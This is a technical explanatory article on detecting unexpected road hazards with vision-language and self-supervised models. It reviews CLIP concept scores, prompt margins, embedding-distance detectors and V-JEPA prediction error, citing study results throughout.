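A hazard can change how well a picture fits the captions on a system's list even if none of them names it. A fallen tree may lower a picture's similarity to "a clear road", so a score that uses this caption can react even if "tree" is not on the list. But this reaction can be misleading. In a racing simulator, a CLIP safety score fell about twenty steps before collisions, but the evidence suggests it mainly tracked how much the view looked like the racetrack described in its captions.

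### An illustration with two concepts

As a simplified example, suppose a vocabulary has only two concepts, "road" and "vehicles", whose embeddings are at right angles. They form the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the third axis represents everything the vocabulary leaves out. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and real concepts overlap.

Suppose an ordinary scene has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), so its similarity is 0.8 to "road" and 0.6 to "vehicles". A fallen tree adds a component along the third axis, changing the embedding to (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). A grey tarpaulin in the lane looks like more road, so it changes the original embedding to (0.96, 0.28, 0) instead.

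| | Ordinary scene | Fallen tree | Grey tarpaulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "road" and "vehicles" | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.48 | 0.96, 0.28 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3.43 |
| Match level (the higher one) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Sharpness (the gap between them) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Part outside the vocabulary | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Distance from the ordinary scene's scores | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

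The tree leaves the ratio of the two scores unchanged, so a detector that uses only their proportions cannot react to it. The match level does fall, because an embedding always has length one, so adding a component along the third axis shortens the components along the other two.

The tarpaulin raises both match level and sharpness. Under MaxLogit and MCM, this scene would therefore score as more familiar than the ordinary one, and no part of it lies outside the vocabulary. Only a comparison with the usual profile, the pattern of concept scores in ordinary scenes, reveals the change. But a harmless traffic jam with the embedding (0.28, 0.96, 0) would be 0.63 away from that profile, further than either hazard, so a detector that uses this comparison needs examples of many ordinary scenes, including traffic jams.

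Smaller hazards change the concept scores less. If the part outside the vocabulary is h, the scores are multiplied by √(1 − h²). For the tree, h is 0.6 and the scores fall to 80% of their original values. For a small object with h = 0.1, they fall only to 99.5%, and the match level drops from 0.800 to 0.796. The outside part itself rises from 0 to 0.1, which should be easier to notice if a program can measure it.

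### Measuring the part outside the vocabulary

When concepts overlap, a program can find the weighted combination of concept embeddings closest to the picture's embedding. Whatever remains is the part outside the vocabulary. This only works with a short vocabulary. Shang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that a vocabulary with as many independent concepts as the embedding has dimensions loses no information. The smaller CLIP models have 512 dimensions, so the 10,000 negative labels that some detectors add would probably leave nothing outside. One way around this is to describe each picture with only a few concepts, as in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024).

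The modality gap, an offset between image and text embeddings described in *Mind the Gap* (2022), is a bigger obstacle. It does little harm to the ranking of labels, but it puts a large part of every image embedding outside the vocabulary, even when a caption describes the picture perfectly well. If a picture's similarity to its correct caption is 0.30, the part outside that caption's direction is √(1 − 0.30²), or 0.95. For a picture that fits the caption badly, with a similarity of 0.17, it is 0.99, so the unfamiliar content has to show up in the small difference between these two values.

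The usual remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, then rescale the results to length one. The SpLiCE paper reports that, for a set of everyday photos and captions, the average similarity before the subtraction was about 0.3 between two images or between two texts, but near zero between an image and a text. Afterwards, all three averages were zero.

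The gap between image and text embeddings can remain even when their averages are equal. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, so subtracting the averages brings this measure to zero. *COMET* (2026), a study of encoders for sound and text, found that the mismatch left after removing the average offset has structure beyond random noise. If the same is true of images, some of what a detector finds outside the vocabulary will come from this remaining mismatch rather than from an unfamiliar object.

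The concept axes are also less dependable than in the illustration. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that CLIP's training loss compares images only with texts. Two captions with the same meaning should end up equally close to a matching picture, but the loss doesn't control how close they are to each other. Adding a synonym could therefore shrink the outside part even though it adds no new meaning.

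*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the effects of the modality gap and the remedy for it both depend on the task, and *Mind the Gap* reports that widening the gap can improve zero-shot classification. A developer who wants to use the outside part as an alarm therefore has to test each correction on that task.

### Models that learn the missing concepts

Researchers have studied incomplete concept lists in concept bottleneck models for several years. Such a model scores a picture on a list of concepts, such as "stripes" and "hooves", then predicts the class from these scores alone. This lets a user see which concepts led to an answer and correct any wrong scores. If the list omits something important, the model can't use it to predict the class.

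In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the list from 85 concepts to 9 and measured the loss of accuracy on pictures of 50 kinds of animal. They also tested a model with a residual, here 20 extra numbers that the network can use for anything the concepts leave out. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 85 concepts | 9 concepts |
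|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concepts and residual | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Classifier given the true value of every concept | 100 | 76.2 |

With nine concepts, the residual recovers almost all the lost accuracy. It also beats the classifier given the true concept values, so the residual must carry information missing from the nine concepts.

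A residual can also make the concepts irrelevant. In a test on bird species with an incomplete concept list, Marcou and colleagues enlarged the residual to 500 numbers. Correcting the concept scores by hand then hardly changed the model's accuracy, because the answer came almost entirely through the residual. They prevented this by adding a loss term that penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts have been corrected.

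Shang and colleagues worked with CLIP. Their model predicts the class from

prediction = A(W·x) + B(U·x)

where x is the image embedding, the rows of W are the text embeddings of the listed concepts, and the rows of U are extra vectors that start out random. A and B are linear classifiers. The program first trains A on the listed concepts, then keeps A fixed while it trains B and U to improve the answers. Finally, it replaces the extra vectors one by one with vectors close to real words. One of these words was "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies. Over six sets of classes, average accuracy rose from 58.1% with the original list to 70.1% with the added concepts.

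Both kinds of residual differ from the outside part in the illustration, which would contain whatever the concepts fail to describe. Training shapes these residuals to tell known classes apart. A direction that separates honeybees from dragonflies may not change at all when a tree falls across the road, so a large residual is not an alarm for novelty. Marcou and colleagues' model might offer a better starting point, because it also learns how the residual usually varies with the concepts. For one concept and one residual number, a corrected concept value c′ moves the residual to

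r′ = mean of r + (covariance of r and c / variance of c) · (c′ − mean of c)

A detector could compare this expected value with the one the network computes and raise an alarm if they differ a lot. The paper uses the formula only to pass corrections on to the residual, so its results don't show whether such an alarm would work.

### High scores for things that are not there

The illustration also assumes that a concept's score reflects whether the concept is in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with parts of objects, such as a bird's beak. It compared pictures of a class with the part visible, pictures of the same class with it not visible, and pictures of another class that lacks the part. The table gives the average CLIP score for the part's name, on a scale where 100 would be a perfect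 match.

| Pictures | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.2 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.6 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which pictures without the part scored higher than those with it. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP did no better than chance on birds. The scores do fall clearly for the other class, which suggests that they depend more on what usually goes with a concept than on the concept itself.

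"Pedestrian" might therefore score highly at any zebra crossing, even with nobody on it. A hazard that leaves the surroundings unchanged could have little effect on any concept score. However, these tests covered parts of objects, such as beaks, and a whole object, such as a cow in the road, is more prominent.

### Prompts meant to catch any hazard

A developer can try to cover unknown hazards with a caption so broad that it does not have to name them, such as "a hazard in the roadway ahead". Pictures of any road may fit this fairly well, so the usual score is a prompt margin:

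margin = similarity to the hazard caption − similarity to a caption such as "normal driving scene"

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested this with CLIP on COOOL, a set of about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards. They added ordinary driving videos to get about 34,000 frames with a hazard and as many without. They wrote captions for seven broad kinds of hazard and for hazards in general, and raised an alarm when the margin exceeded a threshold.

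Two percentages measure how well the alarms overlapped with the hazards in time. The overlap for hazards is the number of frames that are both flagged and hazardous, divided by the number that are flagged, hazardous or both. The overlap for normal driving is the same calculation for unflagged frames and frames without a hazard.

| Captions | Overlap, hazards | Overlap, normal driving |
|---|---|---|
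| Low visibility | 67 | 99 |
| Animal | 53 | 87 |
| Construction zone | 38 | 99 |
| Pedestrian | 37 | 83 |
| Airborne or falling object | 26 | 95 |
| Road debris | 23 | 90 |
| Emergency scene | 4 | 95 |
| Any hazard | 59 | 56 |

Fog or smoke changes the whole image, and the captions for it work best. Debris is small, and Greer and colleagues suspect that it disappears when CLIP shrinks the image. This fits the illustration, in which a small hazard barely changes the concept scores. The high values in the last column are weak evidence of skill, because when hazards of one kind fill only a few frames, even a detector that never raises an alarm has a high overlap with normal driving. The emergency captions behave almost like such a detector.

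The "any hazard" captions matter most for objects that nobody listed. If the two overlaps were computed over all frames together, they correspond to alarms on about 78% of the hazardous frames and 32% of the normal ones. This is well above chance, but the false alarm rate is too high for use in a car.

Greer and colleagues then combined the captions. A system that raised an alarm when any of the seven specific margins passed its threshold did so in 96% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the normal ones. An alarm at any moment in a hazard video counted as a success, so some of the successes must have been accidental. When the system also required agreement from the "any hazard" captions, it raised an alarm in 92% of the hazard videos and 30% of the normal ones. The drawback is that an object outside the seven kinds must resemble both one of them and a hazard in general to raise an alarm.

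These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same videos they report results for. The best threshold for "any hazard", 0.315, also corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of only about 0.003, because CLIP multiplies similarities by up to about 100 before comparing them. Small changes in wording can easily outweigh this difference. For construction zones, the combined overlap score was 0.56 with "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual", but 0.31 with "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard".

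### When blur changes the verdict

Bad weather and dirty lenses can also change a prompt margin. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied seven kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to 2,000 road photographs. The margin was a photograph's similarity to the closest of six hazard captions minus its similarity to the closest of five captions for normal driving, and a positive margin meant "hazard". The table gives the percentage of damaged photographs whose classification changed.

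| Damage | Any change | From hazard to normal | From normal to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Parts of the picture covered | 17.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Low light | 15.4 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Fog | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| JPEG compression | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Lower resolution | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Motion blur, low light and compression mostly suppress the alarm, which is the more dangerous kind of change. Covering parts of the picture mostly triggers it. No caption mentions covered areas, so a margin can evidently react to something outside its vocabulary, though here the reaction is a false alarm. The test compares each result only with the one for the undamaged picture, so it does not measure how often either was correct.

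Richards also checked whether a large movement of the image embedding goes with a large change in the margin. The link was fairly strong for compression, with a rank correlation of 0.71, and weak for covered areas, at 0.27. As long as the same two captions remain the best matches, a mathematical limit applies:

change in margin ≤ L · movement of the image embedding

where L is the distance between the embeddings of the two captions. Richards estimated L at 0.70 to 1.10, but the largest changes observed were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the movement. The damage had therefore moved the embeddings almost at right angles to the line between the two captions, where the margin can't change. An unlisted object could do the same, and the picture's embedding would then be clearly unusual while its hazard score stayed normal.

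### A safety score in a racing simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task such as driving by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. Some researchers base part of this feedback on a CLIP safety score. If the trained driver crashes less often, they may conclude that the score recognises hazards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested this conclusion by computing the score for simulated racing drivers that had never received it.

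Their score compares each frame with eight captions. Four describe safe driving, such as "the racecar is making progress along the racing line". The others describe danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The margin m is the average similarity to the safe captions minus the average similarity to the danger captions, so here a high margin means safety. A further formula turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

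confidence = |2 / (1 + exp(−100·m)) − 1|

A margin of 0.02 gives a confidence of 0.76, and a margin of 0.01 gives 0.46. The formula is flawed because a clearly negative margin would also give a high confidence, but the margin was positive in 99% of frames from the driver's viewpoint.

The main test covered three drivers, 180 episodes and 130 contacts with obstacles, each preceded by at least 20 steps without contact. The researchers compared the frames before each contact with frames from the same episode that did not lead to one. Confidence was 0.16 lower before contacts, and the difference appeared about 20 steps before the contact. To check whether this was only because obstacles were closer, they repeated the comparison using frames with similar distances, directions and times to contact. The difference was still between 0.13 and 0.15, or about 0.8 standard deviations of the confidence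 within an episode. The score therefore gave some warning of a collision that these measures of the obstacle's position did not explain.

### Hazard or scenery?

Tetteh and Fleming found that before contacts, the score was 1.37 standard deviations lower when the nearest obstacle was far away, but only 0.34 lower when it was near, and the near figure is compatible with no change. A score that recognises hazards should show the opposite pattern, falling most when an obstacle is near. The score also fell more when no obstacle lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead (1.80) than when one did (0.79), although the larger figure comes from just eight episodes. The researchers did not formally test these differences.

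Their explanation is that all eight captions describe a racing car on a track. A car that is about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so its view stops matching the captions before any obstacle is close. Several experiments with the captions support this explanation.

Similarity to both "off the track and unsafe" and "centered on the track" fell before contacts. These captions describe opposite conditions, but both mention the track. Similarity to the two captions that describe a collision without mentioning the track showed no clear change.

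The researchers also replaced the four safe captions and measured how the average similarity to the new ones changed before contacts, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Change before contact |
|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.53 |
| The same with "not" added | −0.51 |
| Absurd, such as "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Unrelated, such as "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

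Negating the captions' claim that the car was driving safely made almost no difference, while changing their subject to fruit reversed the result. The scene described in the captions mattered much more than the claim about the car.

Finally, they tried the average similarity to all eight captions, with no distinction between safe and dangerous. Over nine drivers, this average fell by 0.42 standard deviations before contacts, 73% as much as the margin, which fell by 0.58. Plain resemblance to a racetrack therefore gives nearly as strong a warning as the contrast between safety and danger. The captions' shared direction contributes nothing to the margin, because subtracting one group of captions from the other cancels whatever they have in common.

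The contrast between safe and dangerous captions does add something. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, this division gave the third-largest fall. The two divisions that gave larger falls mixed safe captions with dangerous ones.

This behaviour is to be expected given MCM and similar detectors for unlisted objects, which also score how well an image fits a list of captions. But general unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain it, because four novelty scores computed from the same image embeddings without text hardly changed before contacts. Two simple statistics, the amount of edges and the variation in brightness, fell less than the margin did, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out that they work as well as the margin.

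### A larger encoder and other cameras

These caption experiments used ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller models. The larger ViT-L/14 gave different results with the same frames and captions. The table gives the change in score before contacts, in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks values whose 95% interval excludes zero. Qwen2-VL-7B answers questions about pictures, and its score for each caption is its probability of answering "yes".

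| Model and captions | Safe captions | Danger captions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight captions | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
| ViT-L/14, eight captions | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| ViT-B/32, two short labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, eight captions | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |

With ViT-L/14, the similarity to the danger captions rises before a contact, as it should if the encoder recognises the danger. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference from ViT-B/32 to how well each model separates the captions. In ViT-B/32, a safe caption is on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one (0.88 in both cases), so the similarities to the two groups can hardly diverge. Separation is somewhat better with ViT-L/14, and also with the two short labels "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". Better separation allows a danger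 score to rise but doesn't explain what makes it rise. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the experiments on captions and obstacle distance with ViT-L/14, so it may respond to hazards where ViT-B/32 does not.

Whether the score falls clearly also depends on the camera. With ten drivers instead of three, the fall in the score from the driver's viewpoint shrank from 0.80 to 0.45 standard deviations, and three other cameras showing the same moments gave no clear fall. In another simulated task, the score fell clearly from the overhead view but not from the agent's own viewpoint. The researchers found no rule that predicts which camera will work.

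Another experiment tested whether a score has to depend on the picture to make driving safer. In MetaDrive, a simulator of ordinary roads, new drivers received a reward bonus multiplied by the confidence score. The rate of catastrophic failures was 28.1% without a bonus, 19.2% with the real confidence, 21.0% with confidence values copied from a different episode, and 17.6% with a constant 0.85. The study was too small to establish that the real and constant scores work equally well. Still, a bonus that contains no information about the current frame can evidently make driving safer, so fewer crashes are poor evidence that a score recognises hazards.

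### Hazards that no caption names

Tetteh and Fleming's captions mention a crash, a barrier and obstacles, so their study did not test hazards missing from the list. But it shows that a score can fall before an accident without the encoder recognising what the car is about to hit. An unnamed hazard could cause a similar fall if it changed the whole scene. A landslide that hides the road would probably lower the score in this way, much as the fallen tree lowers the match level in the illustration.

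A mattress in the lane ahead of a well-positioned car changes little of the scene. The racing results give little reason to expect an alarm from ViT-B/32, because its warning was weakest when obstacles were near. Adding general captions about collisions may not help, since the two already in the score showed no clear change. It is unclear whether ViT-L/14 would raise an alarm. Its danger score rose, but the captions named the barriers that the cars were hitting, and the score might not have risen for an unnamed object.

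A direct test would show an encoder the same drive with and without an unlisted object, keeping the car's path the same. Tetteh and Fleming did something similar for another purpose, in a task where the hazards were flat discs on the floor. They made the discs taller without changing any movement, and the confidence changed by 0.14 on average, so an object's appearance alone can affect the score. The taller discs should have been easier to see from the agent's own viewpoint, but they did not make the score from that viewpoint a clearly better warning.

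## Does surprise measured without words work better?

A program can measure surprise without captions by comparing a new picture with stored pictures of ordinary scenes, or by predicting what a camera will see and measuring the error. Both measures can rise when an object that nobody has named appears, but they also rise on a new street or with a different camera. In one driving-simulator test, comparison with stored pictures flagged 86% of the frames with anomalies and 5% of the ordinary ones. When the stored pictures came from other routes, it flagged 57% of the ordinary frames.

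### Distance from ordinary scenes

A detector of this kind needs pictures of situations that the system handled well. An image network turns them into embeddings e₁, …, e_N, which the program stores. The nearest-neighbour distance of a new picture with embedding e is

distance = 1 − max cos(e, eᵢ)

The surprise score is zero for an exact copy of a stored picture and grows as the best match gets worse. Some versions use the five best matches instead of one.

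The Mahalanobis distance compares the new picture with the collection as a whole:

D(e) = √( (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the stored embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, D is the square root of the sum of ((eⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)², where σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. Suppose one coordinate varies a lot with daylight (σ = 0.10) and another hardly varies (σ = 0.01). A picture that differs from the average by 0.05 in only the first coordinate has a distance of 0.5, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 5.

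Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance have different weaknesses. If the collection contains only day and night scenes, a strange picture halfway between them lies close to the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance is small even though it resembles no stored picture. Its nearest-neighbour distance would be large. But nearest-neighbour distance weights all directions equally, so it may flag a harmless change in daylight.

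Setting the threshold requires only ordinary pictures. The program computes the distance from each stored picture to its nearest neighbour, excluding the picture itself because that distance would be zero, and picks a value that 95% of these distances stay below. Neighbouring video frames cause a similar problem. If each stored frame has a near-copy from a tenth of a second earlier, with a similarity of 0.99, the threshold will be about 0.01. An ordinary frame from the next day's drive, whose best match has a similarity of 0.93, would then raise an alarm. The program can avoid this by comparing each stored frame only with frames from other drives.

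### A fast check and a slow judge

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines such a distance with a language model in a system called AESOP. The distance check runs many times a second and signals only that something is unusual. The language model then assesses whether it is a hazard and, if so, selects one of several prepared escape plans for the robot.

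In most of the tests, the embeddings come from text. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a language model turns this list into an embedding. Nobody has to list the hazards, but the system still depends on words, because the embedding leaves out any object that the detector fails to describe.

The researchers first tested the fast check on written descriptions of scenes for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. The anomalies included a leaking bleach bottle, a traffic light on a truck and a burning rooftop. Once the stored scenes covered enough of the ordinary objects, the fast check was more accurate than prompting GPT-4 to decide. Covering more kinds of ordinary object helped more than storing more scenes of the same kinds. MPNet, a language model with 110 million weights, did about as well as some models with 7 billion. Whether the check used nearest-neighbour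 or Mahalanobis distance made no significant difference.

Several language models made the slow judgement on unusual scenes from the air taxi set, some dangerous and some harmless. GPT-4 chose an escape plan in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones when told to reason step by step, and in 65% and 6% when told to answer at once. Llama 2 did little better than chance, choosing an escape plan in 52% of the dangerous scenes and 46% of the harmless ones.

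The robot keeps moving while the language model works. AESOP therefore plans a path to every escape area, with all the paths sharing a first stretch that lasts as long as the language model may need. The robot usually slows down to keep every area within reach. In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the area the language model chose. A drone using an earlier planner that ignored the delay did so in only 23% of cases, and one using a planner that planned an escape only after the danger appeared did so in 15%. These figures count arrivals at the chosen area, whether or not it was the right choice.

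The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the computer the researchers used for a real drone, the object detector and MPNet together took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds to reply over the network. The most accurate judge, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds, far too long for the simulated plan. If false alarms came every two seconds, as in the earlier example of a car's camera, the check would often call the judge again before the last answer had arrived, adding to the delay. Sinha and colleagues suggest that future systems could remember which anomalies were harmless and stop flagging them.

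The real drone had to land on a red box surrounded by clutter. It diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one. A keyboard on the ground, an object missing from the drone's stored scenes, triggered the fast check's alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and let the drone land.

The last test used CARLA, a driving simulator, to recreate scenes that had confused real cars, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. The table gives the percentage of frames that each method flagged.

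| Method | Information used | Anomalies flagged | Ordinary frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between MPNet embeddings | True list of objects | 69 | 5 |
| Distance between Mistral embeddings | True list of objects | 95 | 5 |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | Picture | 89 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis distance, car's own object detector | Picture | 40 | 13 |
| Distance between CLIP embeddings | Picture | 86 | 5 |
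| The same, with stored pictures from other routes | Picture | 99 | 57 |

Mistral's 95% is an upper estimate because the simulator supplied the true list of objects instead of the object detector's imperfect one. CLIP did nearly as well as GPT-4V without using words, but its stored pictures included the same routes without the anomalies, so the anomaly was almost the only new thing in view. With stored pictures from other routes, CLIP also flagged more than half of the ordinary frames. Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP's embeddings mix appearance with meaning, so a slightly different street looks anomalous. A car in use would face this harder condition on every new street.

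*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a later trial of AESOP on a robotic crane. The embeddings of raw sensor readings hardly differed from one another, so the researchers translated joint speeds into phrases such as "very slow" before embedding them.

### Comparing patches and objects

A single embedding for the whole picture can't show where the anomaly is, so Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, divided each CARLA picture into 256 patches. They embedded each patch with DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, and compared the embeddings with those of patches from ordinary scenes. Another version used a program to outline the objects, then averaged the patch embeddings within each one. Both versions ignored very small flagged areas. The table gives the percentage of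 frames flagged.

| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Traffic lights on a truck | Stop sign on a billboard | Ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Patches | 57 | 37 | 4 | 36 |
| Whole objects | 37 | 54 | 17 | 17 |

The patch version works best on unfamiliar objects, such as a robot in the road. It almost never flags the stop sign on the billboard, because stop signs and billboards both appear in ordinary scenes. In one picture of a truck with traffic lights, it flagged only the Tesla Cybertruck, a model missing from the stored scenes, and missed the lights. Its false alarms included patches of vegetation and unusual buildings. Overall, it flagged 36% of the anomalies and the same share of ordinary frames.

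Averaging within objects reduced the false alarms and found more of the misplaced traffic lights, but it missed more of the unfamiliar objects. It also relies on another network to outline each object, and that network sometimes split objects into fragments in simulated pictures.

### Predicting an embedding

The other approach treats surprise as a failed prediction. The best-known models for this are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In training, such a model sees part of a picture or video and predicts the embedding of a hidden part. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned in this way from a large collection of videos. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score in a general form, which without the optional input for a robot's actions is

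surprise = d( p(f(context)), g(target) )

Here f embeds the visible part of the video, p predicts the embedding of the hidden part, g computes its actual embedding, and d measures the distance between the two. The hidden part can be the next few frames or an area the program has covered up.

Predicting embeddings has an advantage over predicting pixels because an embedding can leave out unpredictable detail. Leaves rustling in the wind, for example, are impossible to predict pixel by pixel, so a pixel-based surprise score would always be high near trees.

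It also creates a risk, because if f and g gave every video the same embedding, every prediction would be perfect. To prevent this, the weights of g are a running average of the weights of f, so they change more slowly. Jaiswal (2026) switched off this delay in a small JEPA for traffic, in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*. The gap between the highest and lowest average surprise for different kinds of scene shrank from 0.602 to 0.014, so the score barely distinguished between scenes.

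### New events or a new camera?

In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tested whether prediction error can pick out driving clips worth a person's attention, such as those showing reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. They kept V-JEPA 2's encoder unchanged and trained a small predictor on unlabelled clips from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They hid half the patches in each pair of frames, and the predictor estimated the full pair's embedding from the embedding of the partly hidden pair. The surprise score was one minus the cosine similarity between the estimated and true embeddings, averaged over the clip. It therefore measured how hard a scene was to fill in and did not test prediction of future frames.

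They ranked the clips by this score and measured the ranking by average precision (AP). For each clip worth reviewing, AP takes the share of clips ranked at or above it that are worth reviewing, then averages these shares. A random order gives an AP roughly equal to the overall share of clips worth reviewing.

In a test with 32 clips worth reviewing and 32 routine ones, AP was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for a random order. But all the routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the others came from Waymo and BDD100K, which used different cameras. The score separated these two datasets from nuScenes with an AUROC of 96.5%. On 83 clips that all came from nuScenes, 20 of them worth reviewing, the same predictor's AP fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a random order.

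Training the predictor did not help find the interesting clips. An untrained predictor and a nearest-neighbour distance both reached 0.30, and training the predictor on five times as much data gave 0.28. A linear classifier trained on 437 labelled clips reached 0.50 with the same embeddings. Six of its ten top-ranked clips were worth reviewing, compared with three of ten for the prediction error. The embeddings thus contained useful information that the surprise score did not use.

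On the 437 labelled clips, the score reached an AP of 0.32, compared with 0.21 for a random order, and an AUROC of 62%, so the claim that it falls to chance is slightly too strong. The classifier's AUROC was only 66% on clips from scenes left out of its training. Pavuluri and colleagues averaged the embeddings over the whole picture, which may have hidden small events, and tested only one encoder and one kind of masking.

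The jump from 0.29 to 0.89 still shows how easily a detector can score well on a test for the wrong reason. The collections of unlisted objects discussed earlier had the same weakness, since a detector could recognise their style. The problem remained here even though the researchers removed all captions.

### Complex traffic without pictures

Jaiswal avoided the camera problem by not using images. His model received the position, speed, direction and type of the car and up to 20 other road users. It used the first 2.5 seconds of a scene to predict the embedding of the next 2.5. He scored 1,322 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real city driving, and counted 577 as complex because their labels mentioned things like unprotected turns, crossings or nearby pedestrians.

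AP was 0.512, compared with 0.436 for a random order. Jaiswal concludes that prediction error is a practical measure of complexity, but the margin is small. A network with random weights reached 0.489 and did better than the trained model among the top 5% of scenes, where 65% were complex, compared with 56% for the trained model. The scored scenes also appear to include the 80% used for training.

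His results are similar to those of Pavuluri and colleagues, even though their conclusions were opposite. If we take the nuScenes test as the fair one, AP in both studies was about 1.2 times that of a random order.

Scenes of cars stopping at a traffic light with no vehicle ahead had the highest average score, 2.01, even though they are routine. Scenes near several pedestrians had the second-lowest, 1.52, below even stationary traffic. This may be because slow or standing pedestrians are easy to predict, but a driver should still watch them closely.

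The input also limits this approach, because a person or a detector must already have found each road user and assigned it a type. A mattress that the detector missed would not be in the data, so it could raise the score only if other drivers swerved around it.

### The impossible event can be less surprising

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring whether they look surprised. Researchers now test video models in a similar way and treat a higher prediction error for the impossible event as a sign that the model has learned some physics.

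Hristov and colleagues tested this idea with computer-generated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. They made 256 versions of the scene. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames and predicted the embeddings of the other 36.

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible, higher error | Impossible, higher error |
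| Ball keeps falling | Impossible, lower error | Possible, lower error |

In both settings, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped. This means that with a solid platform, the error was lower when the ball passed through it. One simple explanation is that the model predicts that a falling ball will keep falling.

The researchers then set one error threshold on 24 separate scenes. With this threshold, 81% of the videos with an opening were classified correctly but only 27% of those with a platform, so average accuracy was barely above chance. About 69% of the possible events were wrongly flagged, including every ball that landed normally on a platform.

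Despite this failure, the model may still have learned some physics. A linear classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's embeddings distinguished possible events from impossible ones with 58% accuracy on another set of videos, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers using the same embeddings identified which of four colour treatments a video had received with 98% accuracy. In one test, shifting the hue of a whole clip lowered the prediction error, although unusual colours might be expected to raise it.

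These videos are artificial, and a ball on a platform is very different from road traffic. But an error score that rises when an object stops could also rank a car braking for a pedestrian as more surprising than a car hitting one.

### Where in the picture the error arises

Most of these scores average the error over the whole picture, which weakens the signal from a small object. Suppose a mattress covers four of a picture's 196 patches and raises the error in each by 0.5. The average rises by only about 0.01. Taking the highest error of any patch would keep the full 0.5, but a chance error in a single patch could then cause a false alarm. If each patch independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of ordinary pictures would contain at least one.

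Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the two kinds of score on pairs of possible and impossible videos. They marked where and when the two videos in each pair began to differ, then computed the error once over the whole picture and once over only the marked patches. They counted a judgement as correct if the impossible video had the higher error.

For a small V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the error in the marked patches and the error over the whole picture gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the impossible video had the higher error in the marked patches (by 0.069) but the lower error over the whole picture (by 0.017). In another, the impossible video had the lower error in the marked patches, but unrelated errors in the background made its error over the whole picture higher.

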